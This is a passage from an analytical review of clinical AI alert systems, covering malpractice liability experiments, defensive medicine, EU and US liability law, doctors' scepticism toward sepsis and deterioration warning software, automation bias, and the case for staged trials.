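A follow-up study of 282 people, published in Nature Health in March 2026, suggests that evidence of a careful check also helps. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of participants blamed a radiologist who looked at a scan only once, after AI had flagged it, and missed the bleed, compared with 53% when the radiologist had looked at it twice. But reading every scan twice would use up some of the time AI is supposed to save. AJMC (2026) notes that the study can't predict the outcome of real cases.

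*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an earlier experiment on treatment advice, which recruited about 2,000 American adults and analysed answers from 1,356 who passed comprehension checks. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI system about her chemotherapy. The system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor either followed or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated how far a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision on a scale from 1 to 7, so a higher score means less blame.

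Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany.

| Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
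| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Followed advice to give the unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected advice to give the unusual dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

In every group, participants judged a doctor most harshly for rejecting advice to give standard care. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, they judged following it about as defensible as rejecting it. Tobia and colleagues concluded that malpractice law may encourage doctors to follow AI, whereas some legal scholars had expected it to discourage them.

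Among Americans, though, the penalty for rejecting standard advice seems to have shrunk, from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to follow AI would grow as its use became more common. Differences between the two samples may explain part of the fall, and both samples predate the much more capable AI of 2026, so it is hard to say what jurors would think now.

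### How far this applies to continuous monitoring

These experiments leave out much of a real trial. Participants did not hear experts argue for each side or discuss the case with other jurors. They also judged only cases in which someone had been harmed, so the results cannot be used to estimate how often a doctor who dismisses alerts will end up in court.

The radiology results probably apply best to a hospital doctor who reads a sepsis alert, disagrees with it and turns out to be wrong. If the alert triggers a standard protocol, the doctor is also rejecting advice to give standard care, the choice Tobia and colleagues' participants disliked most. But sepsis alerts are wrong more often than the AI in Bernstein's experiment. If jurors learned that about four in five flagged patients did not have sepsis, they might be more forgiving than the 73% figure suggests.

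Another difference could hurt the doctor's defense. A radiologist disagrees with one flag on one scan, whereas a monitored patient may set off several alerts before collapsing. Jurors might see a series of dismissed alerts as repeated negligence or as proof that the system was always raising false alarms, but no experiment has tested which view they would take.

The results apply least well to data from a patient's own watch, where the dispute may be about whether the doctor had to look at the data at all. Participants didn't face that question, because a radiologist clearly has to read the scan. They only had to decide whether the radiologist had read it well enough.

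### Does fear of lawsuits cause unnecessary interventions?

Defensive medicine is care that doctors give, or avoid giving, mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Alerts could encourage it because missing a serious illness is more likely to prompt a lawsuit than ordering an unnecessary blood test, which rarely does the patient much harm. A doctor who thinks an alert has a 2% chance of being right is therefore legally safer ordering the test, even if the patient has little to gain. An unclear result can then start a care cascade.

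Doctors do describe this kind of pressure. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, psychiatrists and other physicians worried about their legal position if their assessment of a patient differed from an AI tool's. *Defensive medicine in dermatological practice* describes a 2012 survey in Chicago in which 96% of trainee doctors and 92% of medical students reported using extra measures of little clinical value. But that survey was not about alerts, and the motives doctors report may not be the ones that drive their decisions.

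There is no direct evidence on whether this fear is justified. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a review of research on doctors' attitudes to medical AI, found only three studies that explored malpractice and four that explored liability. None of the alert trials covered earlier distinguished tests that doctors ordered for legal protection from those they ordered for the patient's sake.

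Doctors who give extra treatment after an alert may simply believe the software, so the treatment doesn't prove they are practicing defensive medicine. In an experiment reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, most physicians gave more doses of a drug to fictional patients whom an AI system had wrongly classified as highly sensitive to it. They did so regardless of their views on AI, even though they faced no risk of a lawsuit in the task.

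Many tests that doctors order to protect themselves from lawsuits are also good medicine. The AMA suggests in *Here's how to make the most of patients' wearable data* that doctors consider checking a wearable's reading with a more valid device, such as a 24-hour blood pressure cuff. This protects both the doctor and the patient, who might otherwise be treated for a condition they do not have. To measure how much the fear of being sued affects doctors' decisions, researchers could show doctors identical alerts and tell a randomly chosen half that the hospital would bear any liability.

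Fear of lawsuits can also put doctors off monitoring altogether. Mello says in Stanford Health Policy's *Exploring Liability Risks of Using AI Tools in Patient Care* that general warnings about liability could lead to overly conservative decisions. Cardiovascular Business' *Protect Your Practice* quotes an expert who calls such reluctance "medico-legal paranoia pointed in the wrong direction". He argues that a patient's lawyer could do more damage by pointing out that the practice had failed to use technology that detects problems sooner.

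### The United States and Europe

Patients who sue have to prove much the same things in the United States and Germany. American juries decide whether the doctor was negligent by choosing between experts hired by each side, while German judges usually appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often settles the question. The German physicians in Tacconelli and colleagues' study, who stood in for such experts, were more lenient than the public in either country. They still gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice, so a German doctor has a similar reason not to overrule an alert.

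The contrast is greater in product liability, which lets an injured person sue a manufacturer over a defective product, often without proving carelessness. Mello and Guha report that American courts have been reluctant to apply it to software. Federal law also blocks state injury claims over some medical devices, mainly high-risk ones that went through the FDA's full approval process.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, defines software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Patients will not have to prove that the developer was careless, and courts can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

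This gives European patients another party to sue, but it does not remove the doctor's duty of care. It is also unclear when a false alert would count as a defect. A developer could argue that a product that warns of frequent false alerts is working as intended.

The EU also regulates AI directly through its AI Act. Many decision-support systems in intensive care count as high-risk under the Act, so they must meet requirements for risk management, transparency and human oversight (De Lazzaro, Barletta and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*). Human oversight may protect patients, but it also leaves a clinician open to blame.

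### Should hospitals or developers pay instead?

Some researchers think doctors carry too much of the risk. Shefali Patil, a management professor at the University of Texas at Austin, said in a university press release quoted by Medical Economics that AI was forcing physicians to flawlessly interpret a technology that even its creators cannot fully explain. Doctors are divided on whether they or developers should be liable, according to *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*.

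Mello and Guha recommend that hospitals use their contracts with developers to divide liability. A developer could agree to pay for errors in the software's output, while the hospital pays for errors caused by poor deployment or misuse. Hospitals are well placed to ask for such terms because many developers are competing for their business. But such a contract doesn't stop a patient from suing the doctor, and a small clinic may have less power to negotiate than a large hospital group.

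Changing the law would go further. In *Hype vs Reality in the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Workflows*, Abd-Alrazaq, Solaiman and colleagues call for national and international rules that divide responsibility among developers, providers and institutions. *Liability of Health Professionals Using Sensors, Telemedicine and Artificial Intelligence* proposes different rules depending on whether the doctor makes the decision or applies one made by an autonomous device. That distinction is hard to draw for most alerts. A doctor is formally free to ignore a sepsis alert, but may have little choice in practice if hospital policy ties the alert to a set of treatments.

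Protecting doctors from liability could also make them less careful. A doctor who cannot lose a lawsuit for following an alert has less reason to check whether it is right, and that bedside check stops a false alert from leading to needless treatment. Making the hospital liable would avoid some of this problem, since the hospital chooses the alert threshold, the staffing and the protocol. But a hospital that fears lawsuits might adopt stricter protocols, which would leave doctors less room to withhold treatment.

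Developer liability could increase false alerts. A company that had to pay for every missed case of sepsis would have a strong reason to lower its alert threshold. Making it pay for harm from false alerts as well would only partly correct this, because most needless tests do too little harm for anyone to sue.

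## Is the scepticism a judgement about evidence or a defence of professional authority?

Most of the scepticism looks like a judgement about evidence, although nobody has tested doctors' motives directly. Doctors' complaints usually match how the alerts performed, and many doctors accept software that leaves the decision to them. Some also show signs of self-protection, mainly fear of being replaced and irritation at losing control over who gets tested. These motives do not settle whether an objection is right, since people can raise sound objections for selfish reasons.

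### What each explanation predicts

The most charitable explanation is that doctors treat an alert like a new drug or screening test and want proof that it improves patients' outcomes before they adopt it. A less flattering explanation is that they are protecting their authority, income or self-image. They may also be showing algorithm aversion, in which people lose confidence in software after seeing it make a mistake, even if it makes fewer mistakes than they do.

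| Explanation | Doctors should trust software more when | Doctors should object most when |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for evidence | Trials show that patients do better | Nobody has tested the effect on patients, or the tests found no benefit |
| Defence of authority or income | It leaves decisions and fees with them | It is good enough to replace their judgement |
| Algorithm aversion | They have not yet seen it fail | They have just seen it fail, however good its overall record |

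These predictions overlap. A doctor who stops trusting an alert after ten false alarms may be learning from experience or overreacting to it. To tell which, we need to know whether the software did better than the doctor.

### Doctors' predictions compared with the software's

Researchers made that comparison for CHARTwatch, the Toronto warning system. Amol Verma, a physician who helped develop it, told CMAJ Podcasts' *AI versus physicians* that his colleagues thought they were already good at predicting which patients would deteriorate. They asked how they could know the tool was useful, and Verma said he would ask the same today. He also thought much early research had been unfair to doctors. In one large study, doctors and software judged photographs of skin, although a dermatologist would normally also question and examine the patient.

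His team therefore asked clinicians about patients they were actually treating. For *Developing and Validating a Prediction Model For Death or Critical Illness* (Verma, Pou-Prom and colleagues, 2023), a research assistant visited the ward on weekdays for four months and asked nurses and doctors which of their patients were likely to die or need intensive care. The staff made 3,374 predictions covering 960 hospital stays. The researchers compared these with predictions from an early version of the model, which were hidden from staff. The table uses one randomly chosen clinician's prediction for each stay.

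| Who predicted deterioration | Patients | Share who died or went to intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Both clinician and model | 11 | 60% |
| Model only | 23 | 35% |
| Clinician only | 54 | 27% |
| Neither | 872 | 4% |

Clinicians alone identified about a third of the patients who deteriorated, the model alone about a quarter, and the two together about half. About 43% of the model's warnings were correct, compared with about 32% of the clinicians'. A false-alarm rate that seems too high for software may therefore be no worse than clinicians' own.

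The model's AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.64 for the clinicians, but the comparison exaggerates the model's advantage. Clinicians could only say whether they expected a patient to deteriorate, while the model gave a graded score, which makes a high AUROC easier to get. If the model had also given only yes-or-no answers, its AUROC would have been about 0.61, judging by the numbers in the table.

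The model and the clinicians also flagged different patients. The model was better than physicians at predicting transfers to intensive care but worse at predicting deaths. Of the patients only the model flagged, 20% went to intensive care, compared with 8% of those only a clinician flagged. Preventing unexpected transfers is one of the main purposes of early warning systems.

Verma's colleagues were therefore right that they could predict deterioration about as well as the software. But of the 61 patients who deteriorated, the model flagged about eight whom the clinicians did not. It might add more at night and at weekends, when the researchers did not ask clinicians for predictions. The comparison also used only the model's scores from the previous 48 hours, whereas over whole stays the model caught 60% of deteriorations. Several of the researchers helped invent a similar system, which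 a start-up later acquired.

The study gives little support to algorithm aversion as an explanation, because the model was not clearly better at forecasting than the doctors who preferred their own judgement. It also suggests that some of the distrust came from experience with simpler tools such as the National Early Warning Score, a points system used in many hospitals, which did much worse than either the clinicians or the model. Doctors who learned to ignore alerts from such scores had good reason to, but they may be wrong to treat newer software the same way.

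### Were the alerts that doctors dismissed right?

*Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System* (Ginestra, Giannini and colleagues, 2019) reports a six-week survey at the University of Pennsylvania, in which staff rated a machine-learning sepsis alert within hours of receiving it. The survey covered 362 alerts. Among respondents, 42% of nurses but only 16% of prescribers (physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants) found the alert helpful, and only 9% of prescribers said it had changed the patient's care.

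Their low opinion fits Giannini's study of the same alert, which found no significant reduction in deaths or in the time to antibiotics.

Many of the alerts proved correct, however. Only 11% of flagged patients met the researchers' criteria for severe sepsis or septic shock at the time of the alert, but 30% did within 48 hours, so about one in five became seriously ill after the alert. A doctor who went straight to the bedside could have found nothing wrong and judged a correct alert useless. The real share may be higher, because the criteria required a laboratory to grow bacteria from the patient's blood or urine, and doctors never confirm the source of infection in up to half of sepsis cases.

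No published figures seem to link each clinician's rating to the patient's outcome, so we do not know how many of the dismissed alerts were right. An early report on the same survey, *Clinician perception of the effectiveness of an automated early warning system*, suggests that some prescribers changed their minds. The share who found the alert helpful rose from 13% within six hours to 33% after 48 hours. But only 30 of the original 83 answered the second time, and those who had come to agree with the alert may have been more likely to reply.

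A correct alert could still be useless if staff already suspected sepsis. In 40% of cases, prescribers believed that the patient already had it. For 27% of flagged patients, staff had already ordered at least two of antibiotics, blood cultures and a lactate test, the usual responses to suspected sepsis. The alert seems to have been more useful for the other patients. Among those who later moved to intensive care, the median time from alert to transfer was 8 hours, compared with 24 hours when the software ran silently. But deaths did not fall even in this group.

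Nurses have less diagnostic authority to lose than prescribers, but that may not explain the gap between the two groups. Nurses thought sepsis was present in only 13% of cases, so the alert gave them more new information. Staff who found the alert helpful also mentioned better communication within the team, and an alert may make it easier for a nurse to call a doctor.

Clinicians at Penn were also sceptical of the hospital's previous sepsis alert, which followed fixed rules rather than using AI. Chen, summarising a survey about it, reports that clinicians acted on the alerts but did not find them beneficial. If doctors were mainly defending themselves against intelligent machines, they would probably be less sceptical of a simple rule.

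Later interviews at Penn point to a mixture of motives. Silvestri, Kmiec and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 clinicians for *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition*. One nurse wanted an alert that would not go off just because a patient's heart rate rose on getting out of bed for the first time in two weeks. Some participants said they would trust the tool more if they had studies and an explanation of how it was built, especially if it gave a surprising result. But some preferred their own overall impression of a patient to an alert without a clear explanation.

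### Do doctors feel threatened?

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 20 doctors and nurses at a community hospital who used TREWS, the Johns Hopkins sepsis system. They described the software as a "second pair of eyes". Most did not understand how it worked, and this did not bother them. When asked what would persuade them to act before a patient had visible symptoms, they suggested a clinical trial, or seeing a patient develop sepsis after someone had dismissed the alert. These answers are consistent with doubts about the evidence for the system.

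The interviews also fit the authority explanation, because TREWS left the final decision to clinicians. It waited for signs of organ trouble before alerting them, so that they could check the warning themselves. Several clinicians feared that regulators might use such systems to standardise care against a clinician's judgement, which could lead to overtreatment. This concern involves both patients' welfare and professional freedom. People may also be reluctant to tell an interviewer that they are protecting their status, and the research team had ties to Bayesian Health, the company behind TREWS.

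Kidney specialists at a London hospital provide a better test, because an app gave them more influence. It warned them about patients with possible kidney injury throughout the hospital, including those under other doctors. For *Implementation of a Digitally Enabled Care Pathway (Part 2)*, Connell, Black and colleagues (2019) interviewed 19 staff. Some said the app saved hours of work or even lives. Others complained about false positives, and some were unsure whether intervening so early helped. A wish to protect their authority can hardly explain the specialists' doubts, since the app had extended it. Several of the researchers worked for DeepMind, which made the app.

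*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* provides direct evidence of self-protection among clinicians at Penda Health, a health care provider in Kenya, who began using an AI tool that advises on patients' care. Seven recalled being sceptical or afraid at first, and their fears included being replaced by it. Their trust grew with training, support from colleagues and improvements to the tool.

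Only two of the 57 hospital clinicians surveyed in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* called AI potentially disruptive, while just over half called it helpful but supplementary. Three-quarters would trust it for stable ward patients, but only 44% would for critically ill ones. They may want stronger evidence when a mistake would do more harm, or they may be protecting their authority over the cases that most require their expertise.

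The experts Giebel and colleagues interviewed in Germany seemed less concerned about evidence. They raised 309 problems with AI decision support, of which 102 were about its users and only 17 were about studies. If missing trials were the main obstacle, one might expect the experts to mention them more often. But only one of the experts represented physicians, and a rarely mentioned problem can still be serious.

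Income is the least convincing part of the self-interest explanation. A doctor who is paid for each visit or test can earn more when worried people come to the clinic because of their watches. Payment also did not seem to explain which physicians in the American Medical Association's survey had integrated wearable data.

Some doctors ignore a tool because they do not know what it can do. Among the 80 trainees who knew about the sepsis alert that Hijjawi and Ssentongo studied, only nine had used the treatment tool linked to it, and 23 did not know that they could open the tool from the alert.

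### Does trust change with experience?

The Kenyan clinicians came to trust their software as they used it, but a group of radiologists lost trust in theirs. *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology* followed them from before the software arrived until they were using it. Beforehand, one trainee said it would be "almost negligent not to look at it". Once they had it, trainees complained about false positives and too much output, and another called it "too junior at the moment". The evaluation attributes the loss of trust to the gap between what the AI promised and how it performed, rather than to resistance to innovation.

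Doctors' trust rose for one tool and fell for another, as we would expect if they respond to how well the tools work. A fixed wish to protect their authority would not produce both changes. Algorithm aversion could still explain part of the radiologists' reaction, because interviews cannot show whether the trainees would have made fewer mistakes than the software.

An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers could give doctors identical warnings, some of them wrong, and tell a randomly chosen half that the warnings came from a colleague and the rest that they came from software. If the same mistakes damaged trust more when doctors thought software had made them, that would be algorithm aversion.

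### When the device arrives before the evidence

With consumer devices, doctors often cannot wait for evidence, because patients already come to them with alerts. Green and colleagues call this a "temporal disruption of evidence". Researchers traditionally test whether a screening programme helps patients before a health system introduces it, but millions of people start using wearables before there is evidence about benefits and harms, which comes later, if at all.

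The paper draws on interviews with 43 Danish family doctors between 2020 and 2025. One had seen several patients whose watches had warned of atrial fibrillation. The doctor could not record the watch's finding in the clinic's system, so she or he did an ECG, found nothing and referred the patients to a cardiologist for several days of monitoring. If such tests do confirm atrial fibrillation, the doctors' guidelines recommend offering an anticoagulant, despite doubts about how much it helps people who feel well.

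Some of the doctors in these interviews liked wearables for patients with a known chronic disease, because the readings helped them adjust drug doses and avoid unnecessary check-ups. They objected mainly to using the devices to look for disease in people who felt well, where the evidence is weaker. A general dislike of technology would not explain that distinction.

Professional control still matters to the doctors. One called the watches' alerts "unauthorized screening" and pointed out that patients arrived with a diagnosis from tests the doctor had never ordered. Danish family doctors decide who gets many tests and specialist appointments, and a watch alert weakens that role. But the role exists partly to protect patients from needless care, so defending it is not purely selfish.

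Green and colleagues also argue that promoters of early detection treat uncertainty as a reason to expand. They cite a project that collected billions of data points on 108 people without symptoms and gave them lifestyle coaching. Every participant had a risk factor or an early stage of disease. Critics objected that the project could not show a benefit because it had no comparison group, and its leaders responded that this called for longer, larger studies. A report for two Danish ministries makes its case with an invented patient, a 60-year-old woman whose watch leads doctors to treat her and "potentially" prevent a stroke, but an invented case cannot show how many real patients would have had a stroke without treatment.

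The paper argues persuasively that the company sells the watch while patients and public health services pay for the follow-up tests and much of the later research. It is less fair to the trial evidence. It cites LOOP to call the life-saving power of continuous heart monitoring "negligible", but LOOP did not rule out a worthwhile reduction in strokes. Green and colleagues want companies to prove health benefits before they sell everyday screening tools, but proving a reduction in strokes could take so long that the device would be obsolete before the trial ended.

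### Accepting alerts too readily

Doctors can also trust software too much, which is called automation bias. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) describes an experiment in which people interpreted X-ray images before and after seeing an AI system's diagnosis and a heatmap. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, with a larger fall of 9.6 points among students.

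By those figures, the advice would do more good than harm if it was right more than about 26% of the time, or 42% for students. Most sepsis alerts are right less often than that, so some resistance to them probably protects patients. The comparison is rough, because the X-ray readers got advice on every image, including normal ones, while sepsis systems alert staff only when they detect a possible case.

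An earlier experiment, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a much larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The first ten suggestions were always correct, which encouraged the radiologists to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

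The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so the effect may be a different size in real hospitals. But the experiment makes it harder to dismiss senior doctors' resistance as pride, since the most experienced readers were the best at rejecting bad advice. Experience may also matter with COMPOSER, the sepsis system in San Diego. *Quantifying Healthcare Provider Perceptions of a Novel Deep Learning Algorithm* (Ramesh, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of staff there, in which those with up to five years' experience were more likely to find its alerts useful. They may have needed the help more, or been less able to see when an alert was wrong.

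Low dismissal rates are therefore not necessarily a good sign. *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems* praises the "remarkable degree of buy-in" among nurses, who dismissed only 5.9% of COMPOSER's alerts over five months. If most of those alerts were false, as is usual for sepsis software, nurses must have failed to dismiss many false ones. This matters most where treatment follows without a bedside check.

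### Does waiting for trials cost lives?

Proponents argue that patients die while doctors wait for perfect evidence. Before the CHARTwatch software was launched, 2.1% of patients died outside palliative care, or 210 in every 10,000. After comparison with other wards, the best estimate is that the software cuts deaths by 21%. If that is right, a hospital that waits to adopt it loses about 44 people it could have saved for every 10,000 such patients it treats. But the confidence interval also includes a 24% increase in deaths, which would mean that adopting the software causes about 50 extra for every 10,000 patients.

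The best estimate favours adoption, and a hospital that had to make a single, final choice might reasonably go ahead. But a hospital can also switch on the software ward by ward in random order, as in the SCREEN trial, and find out during the rollout whether it works. The proponents' argument works against doctors who want to keep the software off until someone else has tested it, but is much weaker against those who only want a staged start.

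Doctors can also ask for too much evidence. A senior cardiologist interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* required proof that AI worked safely "in our patients and in our hospital". Asking for local proof of accuracy is sensible, because Epic's sepsis model performed very differently from one hospital to another. A hospital can check accuracy by running the software silently for a few months. But few hospitals have enough patients to show an effect on deaths, so if each insisted on its own proof of that kind, almost none would adopt anything.

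Sceptics reply that adopting software without a trial makes it hard to run one later. Once staff rely on an alert, they may consider it unethical to switch it off for half their patients, even if nobody has shown that it works. Fetal monitoring is a precedent. Trials of watches face another difficulty because people in the comparison group can buy one.

Companies could avoid this problem by testing new alerts as they release them. A watchmaker could recruit volunteers, switch on the alert for a random half and use medical records to compare strokes, bleeding and procedures over several years. Detecting a benefit as small as the one ARTESiA implies for LOOP's participants would take about 180,000 people at similar risk. The Apple Heart Study enrolled more than twice that many, although most were at much lower risk of stroke.
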